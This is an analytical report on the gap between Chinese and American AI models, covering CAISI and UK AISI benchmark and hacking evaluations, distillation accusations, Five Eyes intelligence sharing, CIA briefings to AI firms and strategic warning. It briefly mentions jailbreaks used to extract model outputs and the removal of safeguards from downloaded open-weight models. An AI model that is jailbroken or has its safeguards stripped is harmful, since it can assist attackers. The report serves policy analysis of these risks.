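By DeepSeek's own results, V4 was about as good as American models released two months before it. By CAISI's results, it was about level with GPT-5, which was eight months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference. Two of CAISI's tests had unpublished questions. One was ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract puzzles on which V4 scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. The other was PortBench, in which a model rewrites a program in another programming language. CAISI had also committed to its list of tests in advance, so it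 could not pick the ones on which V4 did badly.

CAISI next tested GLM-5.2, which the Beijing company Z.ai (formerly Zhipu) released in June 2026. The scores below, in percent, come from CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026). Mythos Preview is a model that Anthropic considered too dangerous for general release.

| Benchmark | DeepSeek V4 Pro | GLM-5.2 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
|---|---|---|---|---|
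| OTIS-AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 97.1 | 98.6 | 100.0 | 99.5 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 90.4 | 91.4 | 95.5 | 92.9 |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 73.6 | 75.3 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| PortBench (rewriting software) | 43.8 | 41.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking puzzles) | 32 (estimate) | 39.3 | 70.5 | 65.6 |
| ExploitBench (building attacks) | not tested | 21.4 | 40.7 | 57.2 |

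All four models score above 90 percent in mathematics and science, so those tests no longer distinguish them. On PortBench, the Chinese models score little more than half as high as the American ones. The secrecy of PortBench's questions explains only part of this gap, because GLM-5.2 also did badly on ExploitBench, whose tasks are public. Those tasks require a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks.

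Outsiders cannot rerun PortBench, and CAISI belongs to the department that administers export controls, so a sceptic might want a second opinion. Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) provides one on hacking. In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, it reported that GLM-5.2 was about level with Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released four months earlier, on the institute's own tasks. CAISI had matched GLM-5.2 to the same model.

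CAISI and UK AISI may still underrate Chinese models a little. GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower until CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai had supplied, and UK AISI made no special effort to draw the best performance from the open-weight models it tested.

The latest tests measure hacking ability, and the results have changed quickly. UK AISI and CAISI tested Moonshot's new model in July for their *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that K3 scored 32.2 percent on ExploitBench, while the top American models averaged 76.2. K3 failed in all 41 tasks to run code of its own choosing on the target, the most serious kind of break-in. The American models did so in 20 on average. In a simulated 32-step takeover of a company network, K3 reached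 step 17 on average and the American models reached between 28 and 29.

In December 2026 UK AISI tested the successor, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on new simulated networks. It completed the full attack on one of them in three of ten attempts, while Anthropic's restricted Claude Mythos 5 did so in two of ten, according to *Chinese open-weight AI model matches Anthropic’s Mythos at hacking, UK tests find* (Martin, 2026). Ten attempts are too few to show which is better, but the two models performed at about the same level. Neither broke into the institute's hardest network, though two newer OpenAI models already had.

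### Turning scores into months

To calculate a capability gap, CAISI first reduces each model's results to one number. It borrows a technique from school examinations, treating models as pupils and tasks as questions. Each model gets an ability score, θ, and each task a difficulty score, δ, chosen to fit the record of successes and failures as closely as possible. On CAISI's scale, the probability that a model completes a task is

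p = 1 / (1 + 10^((δ − θ)/400))

A lead of 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten. V4 scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, a lead of 460 points, which multiplies the odds by about 14. On a task that V4 completes half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed about 93 percent of the time.

The analyst then looks for an earlier American model with the same score and compares release dates. V4, released in April 2026, matched GPT-5, released in August 2025, so the gap was about eight months. GLM-5.2 matched GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, so its gap was about six months. Epoch AI makes similar comparisons with its own index, which also combines many benchmarks.

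| Source | What it compares | Gap in months |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, since 2023 | Best Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 on average, from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, since January 2026 | Best open-weight and closed models, general ability | 4 on average |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro, general ability | 8 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, general ability | 6 |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2, hacking | 4 |
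| UK AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, hacking | 4 to 7 |

Some of the spread comes from differences in what the testers measured. CAISI's published scores for GLM-5.2 leave out abstract reasoning, one of V4's weak areas, so the apparent drop from eight months to six may partly reflect easier tests. Timing also contributes, because the gap is shortest on the day a Chinese developer releases a new leading model and grows by a day every day until the next such release.

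Analysts can get different answers from the same data. Epoch AI's average gap of four months between open-weight and closed models corresponds to 8 points on its index. But Epoch AI also found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate, gaining 8 points would take nearly seven months. The most likely explanation is that the frontier rose faster than its trend in 2026. UK AISI saw some of its largest jumps in hacking ability that April, with Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. A jump like that widens the gap in points immediately, but the gap in months can grow only as time passes, so an official who hears only the number of months could miss a sudden lead.

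Percentages are a worse measure of the performance gap. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent, the lowest on record. A 3 percent gap means very little on a test where every model scores above 90.

The highest recent figure is a forecast from late November that Chinese models might trail by up to nine months because of export controls and a crackdown on distillation (Ahmed, 2026, *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*). Moonshot expects its usual six months between major releases to stretch to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). If each new model still arrived six months behind the frontier, a 12-month interval would widen the gap just before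 the next release from 12 months to 18.

Members of Congress worry more about the gap closing. In November 2026 the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report on American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. Over seven months they had collected documents from companies including Airbnb and DoorDash and heard classified briefings. They concluded that Chinese models were no longer "safely six months behind" in critical areas of national security, particularly cybersecurity.

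Their main example was a Z.ai model. An American developer said in September that it could build complete attacks about as well as Mythos Preview, which is five months older. That gap is only slightly under six months, so the example better supports the committees' doubts about "safely", since anyone can download the model and remove its safeguards for a few thousand dollars.

### How copying distorts the scores

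Distillation, or training a model on a stronger model's answers, makes all these scores harder to interpret. A distilled model can do well on tests even if its developer has not learned how to produce such answers without help. Its score is therefore a poor guide to whether the developer could build the next model alone, though it fairly measures what the current one can do.

American officials say this happens on a huge scale. In an April 2026 White House memo, Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, accused Chinese entities of using "tens of thousands of proxy accounts" to avoid detection, as quoted in ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’*. He wrote that they also used jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round a model's safeguards. China's foreign ministry called the charge "slander", according to the news site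 4o4 AI.

On 8 September the NSA, the FBI and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) named six companies in a joint advisory: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai. The agencies said the companies had extracted billions of tokens, or fragments of text, in millions of exchanges with American models since at least late 2024, as MeriTalk reported. The targets were versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok.

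The companies spread their requests across the developers' own interfaces, cloud providers and resellers that hide the customer's identity, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn*. The agencies said the Chinese government was probably aware. CyberScoop quoted their judgement that distillation was "the core—not merely a supplement" of the companies' development strategy.

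American developers and cloud providers can see the volume, routes and targets of the activity in their own records, so those records are probably the main basis for the advisory. Anthropic had made similar accusations in February. But usage records could not show what Beijing knew, and the agencies said only that officials there "likely" knew. The agencies may have based that judgement on intercepts or informants, or inferred it from the scale of the activity.

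The House committees concluded that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on capabilities extracted from American models, and added that American firms were helping to supply the training data. Kratsios argued that developers who rely on distillation build on "fragile foundations", according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). If he is right, Chinese developers should struggle to keep up once American companies block distillation of their models.

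The public accusations give numbers of accounts and tokens, but these don't show how many months the copying saved. Developers usually begin by training a frontier model on trillions of tokens, so billions of copied tokens could supply only a small share of the data. They could still matter a great deal later in training, when developers use far fewer but good examples to teach the model to reason and use tools. Copied answers also don't provide the chips and engineering needed to train a model the size of Kimi K3. It has 2.8 trillion parameters and was by far the largest open-weight model when Moonshot announced it (scaling01, 2026, *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*).

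Individual cases of distillation are hard to prove. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested GLM-5.2 might be an "illegal distillation" of GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, and that Z.ai did not respond when asked.

K3's weakness at hacking looked like indirect evidence of copying. Anthropic blocks advanced requests for help with attacks, so a model trained on Claude's answers would see few examples of them. The Decoder argued that K3 could therefore match Western models on ordinary benchmarks but lack their deeper hacking skills. That explanation fits the July results well but is hard to reconcile with December's. If K3.1 Pro matches Mythos 5 in the skill that is hardest to copy, Moonshot either found another source of examples or developed its own way to teach the skill. The second possibility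 would mean that Moonshot depends less on American models than the official accusations imply.

American companies are now cutting off the copying, and Washington tightened access to chips in the same month, as The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future* reports. The first measure alone might have settled the matter over the coming year. With both in place, it will be hard to tell which one caused it if Chinese models fall further behind in 2027.

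### Informants and intercepted messages

Very little is public about American spying on Chinese AI companies. The House committees attached a classified annex to their November report, so secret material on the subject exists, but its origin is unknown.

In the best-known precedent, the NSA broke into Huawei's servers and monitored its executives' communications, according to 2014 reports in *The New York Times* and *Der Spiegel* based on documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden. Similar access to an AI company could give an agency the test scores of an unreleased model or the details of a failed training run, but nothing on the public record confirms that any agency has such access.

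Hannas and Chang wrote that classified sources contribute "relatively little" to decisions on technology policy. They cited a figure, used in both countries, that 85 percent of intelligence on science and technology comes from open sources. But both writers spent years in open-source work, and the figure covers all of science. The share is probably lower for the training methods of a company that has stopped publishing them.

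American analysts can also learn from distillation, without spying abroad. When a Chinese developer trains a model on answers from Claude or GPT, its questions pass through American companies' computers and show which skills the developer is trying to acquire.

### Models held back from release

The published gaps cover only models that outside testers could use, and a company's best model may still be private. If a developer released a model every six months and finished each one two months before its release, foreign testers would be measuring its second-best model for a third of the year.

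Chinese developers may hold models back for longer. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai delayed publishing the parameters of GLM-5.3 for two weeks in August 2026 because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws. A month earlier, policy analysts had warned that Beijing might soon change its rules on open-weight releases, according to Shen's *China’s AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (2026). The House committees also cited reports that Beijing had considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models.

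That would be a loss for the agencies that watch China. CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2 and ran it on its own servers, so Z.ai could not see the test questions or substitute a different version. When CAISI and UK AISI tested Kimi K3, Moonshot had not yet published its parameters, and the institutes ran only a selection of their hacking tests because of how the model was hosted.

The published files also help analysts estimate how much computing a developer used. Training takes roughly six operations for each token and each parameter that the model uses to process it. DeepSeek V3 uses 37 billion of its parameters at a time, and DeepSeek reported training it on 14.8 trillion tokens:

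6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations

That is about a fiftieth of what the 100-megawatt site in the earlier example could do in 90 days. Analysts can count the parameters in the files, but they have to trust the developer's token count or estimate it themselves.

If Chinese developers stopped publishing their models' parameters, foreign testers would have to send their questions through the developers' services, as Chinese companies do with Claude and GPT. The developers could then read the questions, block accounts that seemed to belong to a government, or quietly answer with a weaker model.

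## What do the Five Eyes, other allies and AI companies share?

The members of the Five Eyes routinely give one another most of their signals intelligence. Other allies get selected reports, sometimes because the US government wants them to block a sale. In December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA also gives American AI companies secret briefings on China, which may break a rule that US agencies have followed for decades.

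### How Five Eyes sharing works

The Five Eyes alliance grew out of the UKUSA Agreement, which American and British signals intelligence officials signed in March 1946. Each side promised to share intercepted messages, decrypted and translated texts, and its codebreaking methods. Either could hold back a subject only if the other agreed. Canada, Australia and New Zealand became full partners over the next decade. The American and British governments published the agreement in 2010, but most of the published texts date from the 1940s and 1950s, so outsiders don't know what exceptions the partners make today.

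The agreement covers only signals intelligence. If Britain's GCHQ intercepted a call between a chip smuggler and a buyer in Shenzhen, the NSA would normally get the transcript. If an engineer in Shenzhen told a CIA officer about the smuggling, the CIA would decide case by case whether to tell London.

American agencies control release by marking each document. A report marked NOFORN may not go to any foreign government, even a Five Eyes member. "REL TO USA, FVEY" allows release to all five countries. ORCON, short for "originator controlled", means a recipient must ask the agency that wrote the report before passing it on. To reach more readers, analysts can add a "tearline" version, which gives the main finding but leaves out how they know it.

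These marks can shut out close allies at short notice. In July 2025, according to CBS News, Tulsi Gabbard, then Director of National Intelligence, ordered agencies not to share intelligence on the Russia–Ukraine peace talks with any foreign partner. Washington could have a commercial reason to withhold intelligence on chips too, since allied companies compete with American ones. Nobody outside government knows how much American reporting on Chinese AI is marked NOFORN.

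A country that receives a partner's intelligence may not pass it to anyone else without the partner's consent. British officials call this the control principle. They defended it in the case of Binyam Mohamed, a former Guantánamo detainee, arguing that the United States would share less if judges published seven paragraphs based on American intelligence. The Court of Appeal ordered publication in 2010, partly because an American court had already made similar facts public. Parliament later made such disclosures harder.

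The same principle limits the use of shared intelligence in export controls. If a British intercept exposed a smuggling route through Malaysia, American officials would need Britain's permission to show the intercept to the Malaysian government or use it in an American court. They might instead use it as a lead and look for customs records that prove the same thing.

### What the other four members have said

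| Country | Signals intelligence | Human sources and domestic security | Assessments for ministers |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | GCHQ | MI6 and MI5 | Joint Intelligence Organisation |
| Canada | Communications Security Establishment | Canadian Security Intelligence Service | Intelligence Assessment Secretariat |
| Australia | Australian Signals Directorate | Australian Secret Intelligence Service and Australian Security Intelligence Organisation | Office of National Intelligence |
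| New Zealand | Government Communications Security Bureau | New Zealand Security Intelligence Service | National Assessments Bureau |

In October 2023 the heads of the Five Eyes' domestic security services appeared together in public for the first time, at Stanford University. They accused China of stealing technology, including AI, on an enormous scale. Ken McCallum, the head of MI5, said that Chinese agents had approached more than 20,000 people in Britain online.

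Britain has published the most detailed evidence on Chinese models, but it came from UK AISI, part of the science ministry rather than an intelligence service. GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre has written mainly about how AI will help hackers. Its May 2025 forecast discussed capable states in general and did not compare national AI programmes.

Canada's signals agency wrote in March 2025 that foreign states, especially China, were collecting billions of pieces of data on politicians and ordinary citizens around the world. AI lets their analysts search these collections quickly. Australia banned DeepSeek's products from federal government devices in February 2025, and its home affairs minister said he had acted on advice from the intelligence agencies. Australia also hosts Pine Gap, a joint base that receives data from American satellites.

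In June 2026 New Zealand's cyber security centre (NCSC), which is part of the country's signals intelligence agency, joined its Five Eyes partners in a public call to prepare for AI-assisted hacking. NCSC's *Leaders of Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Call to Action* (2026) also says that the centre was using frontier models and working with their developers to understand the risks.

The four governments have said much more publicly about what China steals and how it uses AI than about how good its models are. Their secret assessments may cover model quality in more detail. The consent rule may be one reason they publish so little on it, because an allied estimate that draws on American intercepts would need American approval first.

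### The Dutch and the machines that make chips

The Netherlands matters because it is home to ASML, the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips. According to a Reuters investigation published in January 2020, American officials gave the Dutch prime minister, Mark Rutte, an intelligence report in July 2019 on the possible consequences of China getting the technology. ASML was then waiting to ship a machine to a Chinese customer, and the Dutch government soon decided not to renew the export licence. The report may not have been decisive, because the Americans had already been lobbying for months.

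The Dutch have their own intelligence on the subject. During the 2023–24 parliamentary session, members asked about chip machines that ASML had planned to deliver to China in late 2023 but could not. In an answer published by the Tweede Kamer, the lower house, ministers said such machines could help make chips for advanced weapons. They also said the MIVD, the Dutch military intelligence service, had confirmed that China was seeking Dutch lithography knowledge for its military development.

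That is good evidence that ministers use the MIVD's analysis to justify the controls, but weak evidence about individual licences, because advice on particular buyers is secret. The MIVD's report on 2025 also listed AI among the technologies that China prioritises for its armed forces.

ASML says that suppliers cannot judge whether a Chinese chipmaker should face export controls and that "national security is the responsibility of governments", according to Techzine's *ASML supplied essential component to military institute in China*. The company was responding to a report by the Dutch television programme Nieuwsuur that it had supplied a part to a Chinese military institute. ASML also said the parts in question were old and needed no licence.

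The Dutch services do stop individual shipments in another field, equipment for research related to weapons of mass destruction. The AIVD (2026) reported that it and the MIVD had kept such equipment from reaching countries of concern several times in 2025, with help from customs authorities and foreign intelligence services. Iran and Russia had been using detours through countries such as the United Arab Emirates, Turkey and Kazakhstan. The same customs and intelligence contacts could help to trace a chip machine, though the AIVD did not describe such a case in that account.

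Shared intelligence can also be wrong, or look wrong to the people who receive it. In 2026 the American commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, told ASML executives that Washington believed an EUV machine could be operating in China. ASML denied it (Gore-Langton, 2026, *ASML denies US accusation an advanced machine reached China*, citing Bloomberg). Each machine weighs about 180 tonnes and needs regular servicing, and ASML has sold them to only a handful of companies, so the company should notice if one went missing. Reuters reported in December 2025 that a team in Shenzhen, including former ASML engineers, had built its own prototype, which could also explain signs of EUV work in China. Without seeing the American evidence, outsiders cannot tell whether it pointed to a smuggled machine or a Chinese one.

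Cooperation has drawbacks for the Dutch services. During a dispute over Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands, the Chinese government published the names of several AIVD and MIVD employees, according to a newspaper report that prompted parliamentary questions recorded in the Tweede Kamer's *Aanhangsel van de Handelingen* (2026). The services have also become more cautious in their relations with Washington. The heads of both told the newspaper de Volkskrant in October 2025 that they sometimes withheld information from the Americans, partly because they feared political misuse.

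Washington can also put pressure on its allies. In June 2026 the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, signed up to Pax Silica, a US-led pact on chips and AI. The same week his government was lobbying against the MATCH Act, an American bill that would let Washington block some of ASML's sales to China (Gore-Langton, 2026, *Netherlands joins US chip pact while fighting ASML export curbs*). By December he was making an urgent trip to Washington to try to stop it (The Hague Insider, 2026, *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions*). If the bill passes, American officials will have less need to persuade the Dutch with intelligence.

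### Japan, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore

Japan makes many of the machines and chemicals that chip factories need. Its economy ministry has required licences to export 23 kinds of chipmaking equipment since July 2023. Japanese companies used to have trouble receiving classified warnings because few employees outside the defence industry had security clearances. A law in force since May 2025 created clearances for economic security, so the government can now tell an equipment maker more about a suspicious customer.

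South Korea's National Intelligence Service protects the country's chip companies from theft and works with prosecutors on cases involving engineers who sell secrets. It learns from this work which steps Chinese memory makers are struggling with, which is useful because high-bandwidth memory is one of the main limits on China's production of AI chips. In February 2025 the service also accused the Chinese AI app DeepSeek of collecting excessive personal data and said the app's answers to sensitive questions varied with the language of the question.

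The Investigation Bureau of Taiwan's justice ministry looks for Chinese companies that secretly recruit local engineers. In March 2025 it said it was investigating eleven, including SMIC, China's leading chipmaker. But the best-known lead involving Taiwan's chip industry came from a private Canadian laboratory, TechInsights. In October 2024 it took apart a Huawei AI processor and found a chip made by TSMC, the Taiwanese company that produces most of the world's advanced chips. TSMC reported the matter to the US Commerce Department.

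Singapore makes few advanced AI chips, but many companies there buy and resell them. In February 2025 its prosecutors charged three men with fraud over servers that had gone on to Malaysia and may have contained Nvidia chips. A minister said the investigation began with an anonymous tip. Singapore has also worked with American officials to check a company suspected of diverting chips. Courts and parliaments have made far more public about this police and customs work than about the four governments' spying on Chinese AI.

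### The CIA's briefings for AI companies

On 8 December 2026 the Washington Post reported that the CIA was sharing top-secret intelligence and analysis on China's AI work with American developers. A former official said the agency had set up a new unit to do this, according to TechSpot's *The CIA is now briefing OpenAI, Anthropic and Google* (2026). The briefings cover where Beijing is making progress, where it is struggling, and which American technologies Chinese spies are trying to get.

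The Post's sources were one current and two former officials. Two of them named OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Elon Musk's xAI as recipients, but the newspaper could not confirm which companies take part or how detailed the material is. Neither the companies nor the CIA commented. The current official said that Congress knew. *China ‘gravely concerned’ by report of CIA intelligence for US AI labs* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Post disclosed its content partnership with OpenAI.

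Three officials' accounts are reasonable evidence that the briefings exist, and the plan fits earlier public statements by the CIA's leaders. In May 2025 its deputy director, Michael Ellis, said the agency wanted to help American companies keep "a decisive technological advantage" in AI, chips and other fields, according to Axios' *Tech race with China is top intel priority, deputy CIA director says* (2025).

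The effect of shared intelligence on American models is harder to guess. Top-secret material normally goes only to people with security clearances, who see it in secure rooms and may not repeat it to colleagues without clearances. An executive who learned that a Chinese company had abandoned a particular approach could steer money away from it but could not tell most of the engineers why.

How controversial the briefings are also depends on what the CIA tells the companies. A warning that Chinese spies want a certain file is ordinary counterintelligence, and American agencies have given companies such warnings for years. A general account of China's strengths is more controversial. Passing on a stolen training recipe would be the clearest case of the government taking a foreign company's secret to help its competitors.

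### The rule against spying for business

The Post wrote that the briefings "appear to break with a long-standing policy", as quoted in Political Wire's *CIA Sharing Secret Intelligence with Top AI Companies* (2026). The policy predates any public order that contains it. Rascoff traced it back at least forty years in a law review article and called it "peculiar" in many respects. He quoted Robert Gates, a former CIA director, who said American agencies did not break into foreign companies to collect business information for American ones.

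President Obama put the rule in writing in January 2014, in Presidential Policy Directive 28 on signals intelligence. It allowed agencies to collect foreign companies' trade secrets only to protect the security of the United States or its allies, not "to afford a competitive advantage" to American companies. Under a footnote, looking for violations of trade rules or sanctions did not count as seeking such an advantage, so the NSA could still track smuggled AI chips.

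President Biden repeated the ban in Executive Order 14086 in October 2022. On the same day he revoked most of Obama's 2014 directive, including its version of the ban. The 2022 order is therefore the current rule, although many accounts still cite the directive as if it were.

Both texts are narrower than the policy that Gates described. They apply to signals intelligence, so they don't directly cover documents that a CIA informant steals. They also restrict the purpose of collection, so a government lawyer could argue that the CIA studied a Chinese AI company for national security reasons and only later decided to share what it had learned. The CIA declined to tell the Post how the briefings fit with the 2022 order.

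Cold War practice offers some support for that argument. According to TechSpot, the CIA stole plans for Soviet weapons and passed them to American defence contractors. But those contractors were building weapons for the US government, whereas AI companies sell most of their services to private customers.

The Five Eyes agreement may be another obstacle to briefing companies. Its 1946 text required the Americans and the British to get each other's consent before giving signals intelligence to anyone who would exploit it commercially. If that clause still applies, the CIA would need British consent before using intercepts to brief companies that would profit from them.

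### Should Washington drop the rule?

David Cohen, a former deputy director of the CIA, thinks the United States should formally lift the ban. In *The Case for Economic Espionage* (Cohen, October 2026), he argues that the original reasons for it no longer apply. Governments once paid for most of the inventions that mattered to national security, but private companies now produce many of them, including in AI, and China has caught up or is catching up in several fields. Cohen cites a Center for Strategic and International Studies count of 224 cases of Chinese-sponsored espionage against the United States between 2000 and 2023, more than half of which targeted commercial technology.

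Baker (2025) had made a similar case eighteen months earlier in *Should American Spies Steal Commercial Secrets?* The ban partly reflected free-market beliefs, and he saw less reason to keep it because both American parties had given up free-market economics in favour of tariffs and subsidies for strategic industries.

Cohen's history of proposals to use intelligence to help companies shows that much of the resistance came from inside the agencies. The Nixon administration considered giving intelligence to Detroit's carmakers as Japanese competition grew, but an advisory board called the plan "inappropriate". As CIA director in the late 1970s, Stansfield Turner met strong opposition at the agency when he raised economic espionage. In the early 1990s, a CIA officer told Gates that he would give his life for his country "but not for a company". By contrast, the former French intelligence chief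 Pierre Marion acknowledged that President Mitterrand had ordered the theft of American companies' secrets.

Cohen would limit American spying of this kind to China, Russia, Iran and North Korea, and would share the results only in named fields of frontier technology. 观察者网's *CIA前高官直说了* (2026), a Chinese news report based on the South China Morning Post, reports these limits and objections from Peter Chase, a former American diplomat at the German Marshall Fund. Chase warned that officials with valuable secrets to give away may become corrupt, and that choosing the recipients would be messy. He also asked who would apply for patents in a country known for stealing technology and giving it to other companies.

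Cohen had anticipated some of this and called for strict oversight to keep out political and personal interests. But any choice of recipients would still favour somebody. If the CIA briefs the five companies the Post named, it helps the largest developers and leaves out start-ups that compete with them.

AI is also one of the weaker cases for dropping the ban. Cohen accepts that the old policy made sense while the United States had more to lose than to gain from commercial spying. The United States still leads in AI by some months, and Chinese developers publish many of their methods and model parameters, so an American AI company would learn less from stolen Chinese secrets than a battery maker might from stolen battery designs. The most useful secrets would probably be about unreleased models and failed experiments.

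The evidence on whether American restraint changes Chinese behaviour is mixed. In September 2015 Presidents Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would hack to steal trade secrets for its companies' benefit. Security researchers saw fewer Chinese break-ins around that time, but the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, so any pause it produced was short.

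Beijing now says that Washington does what it accuses others of doing. On 8 September, Ellis told a conference that competition with China required the CIA to pursue different intelligence targets, MeriTalk reported. Three days later, China's commerce ministry condemned him for treating Chinese companies as legitimate targets and accused the United States of "bandit logic", according to Xinhua's *China slams U.S. espionage against Chinese enterprises* (2026). The ministry also threatened to punish offenders under China's Counter-Espionage Law. CNA's *China slams 'bandit' CIA after economic espionage remarks* (2026) noted that the two countries' leaders were due to meet shortly afterwards.

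After the Post's report, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning said that American agencies had "stolen trade secrets from other countries". China was already tightening its own rules. In October its commerce ministry published draft measures to protect trade secrets from foreigners, and its science ministry proposed export restrictions on 14 technologies, some of them in AI. Such measures could make Chinese companies publish less.

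### What companies tell the agencies

American AI developers can find information in their own records that intelligence agencies would struggle to collect abroad. In February 2024 OpenAI and Microsoft named five hacking groups linked to foreign states, two of them Chinese, that had used OpenAI's models. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign that it attributed to Chinese state hackers, who had used Claude to attack companies and government bodies. According to Anthropic's own report, the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work, though The Cipher Brief describes the attack as fully automated. Anthropic said it coordinated with the authorities during its investigation but did not specify what it gave them.

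Company logs, probably the main basis for the September 2026 advisory on distillation, can also give a rough clue to the quality of Chinese models. If state hackers risk using Claude, they may not have a good enough model at home. If they stop, Chinese models may have improved, or the hackers may have become better at hiding. By December 2026 an improvement in Chinese models had become a more plausible explanation, because one of Moonshot's models had performed about as well as Mythos 5 in British hacking tests.

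AI companies mostly choose what to hand over. American law restricts what customer information communications providers may volunteer to the government, though it lets them disclose information to protect their own property. Courts have barely tested how this law applies to AI chatbots.

Companies also have a reason to report the most alarming cases if they want tighter chip controls or action against Chinese competitors that copy their models. Analysts can reduce the risk of selective reporting by comparing several companies' records, because a pattern that appears at OpenAI, Google and Anthropic is harder to explain by one company's lobbying.

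### The companies as targets

Chinese intelligence has good reasons to spy on the same companies. At the House Intelligence Committee's July 2026 hearing, Frank Cilluffo, a homeland security official under George W. Bush, said that anyone working for China's Ministry of State Security today would be "looking at frontier model companies". H. R. McMaster, a national security adviser in Trump's first term, said that counterterrorism after 2001 had drawn resources away from tracking Chinese spies inside American firms. Ben Buchanan, who advised the Biden White House on AI, told the committee that counterintelligence now had to cover many more private companies, as DiMolfetta reported.

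The White House has told national security agencies to help protect American AI. But DiMolfetta noted that it had not set up a dedicated counterintelligence framework for AI, although recent orders had given the FBI and the intelligence agencies specific work to protect quantum research. Feith argues more broadly that counterintelligence is still organised as it was in the Cold War, when the most sensitive technology was in government laboratories and defence companies. In one of his scenarios, China's army uses a frontier model stolen from an American laboratory to exploit weaknesses in US military networks and take American forces in the Pacific offline.

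In the best-documented theft so far, Linwei Ding, a software engineer at Google, copied more than a thousand confidential files on its AI chips and data centres to a personal account while he was involved with two Chinese technology companies. In January 2026 a San Francisco jury found him guilty of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. Steptoe's *FBI warns of evolving tactics in trade secret theft and economic espionage* describes a conviction early that year as the Justice Department's first for stealing confidential AI technology to benefit a foreign adversary.

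Ding already had access to the files through his job. Tromblay (2025), in *From Outside Assaults to Insider Threats*, considers insiders like him the most damaging channel for Chinese economic espionage, ahead of hackers. But stricter employee screening could bring many Chinese and Chinese-American researchers, who do much of the work at American AI companies, under suspicion for no good reason. Magnier (2026), in *US hearing warns Chinese economic espionage now targets AI*, reports that some witnesses at a June 2026 House hearing on Chinese espionage cautioned against broad anti-China measures.

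The threat from insiders also makes the CIA's briefings riskier. Suppose the agency tells an American developer that a Chinese rival's latest training run has failed. If a Chinese spy at the American company hears about the briefing, investigators in Beijing can look for the informant among the few people who knew about the failure.

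## What counts as strategic warning of a foreign AI advance?

To give strategic warning of a foreign AI advance, analysts have to tell decision-makers what danger is developing, how likely it is and how much time is left to act. American and allied agencies have published a good deal about AI and about China, but little of it meets that standard, though their classified reports may do better.

### How a warning differs from other intelligence

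The best-known textbook on strategic warning is *Anticipating Surprise* (Grabo, 2002). Cynthia Grabo, an American intelligence analyst from 1942 to 1980, wrote it in the early 1970s to train other analysts, and for about thirty years only people with clearances could read it. She treats strategic warning as the earliest warning agencies can give, sometimes months before an attack. Tactical warning comes when the attackers are already moving and a radar operator or front-line commander can detect them.

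Grabo's definition of warning intelligence covers military action and terrorism, so a new AI model would hardly count until somebody prepared to use it. Davis (2003), in *Strategic Warning*, a paper for a CIA research centre, offers a wider definition that suits technology better. He wants analysts to alert policymakers to important changes in the level or kind of threat, well before there are signs of a particular attack. He sees accurate prediction as only a means to the real goal of limiting damage.

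The examples below show how the same subject can produce four kinds of statement. Only the first is real.

| Kind of statement | Example |
|---|---|
| Current report | CAISI finds that GLM-5.2 is about four months behind American models at hacking |
| Estimate | The gap will probably stay between three and six months through 2027 |
| Strategic warning | There is a 60 percent chance that within a year Chinese state hackers will have a model that can break into power companies unaided, so grid operators need better defences before then |
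| Tactical warning | Such a model is attacking a particular power company tonight |

Grabo thought current reports, which cover the latest news, were a poor basis for warning because preparations for war often go back months and the last days before an attack can be unusually quiet. She advised analysts to list every odd event by the date it happened, even if they learned of it much later. A Chinese researcher's resignation in March, a chip delivery in May and a power contract in June might seem dull in separate daily summaries but worrying when listed together. A developer that stops publishing would also appear in fewer daily reports, at a time when analysts should be paying it more attention.

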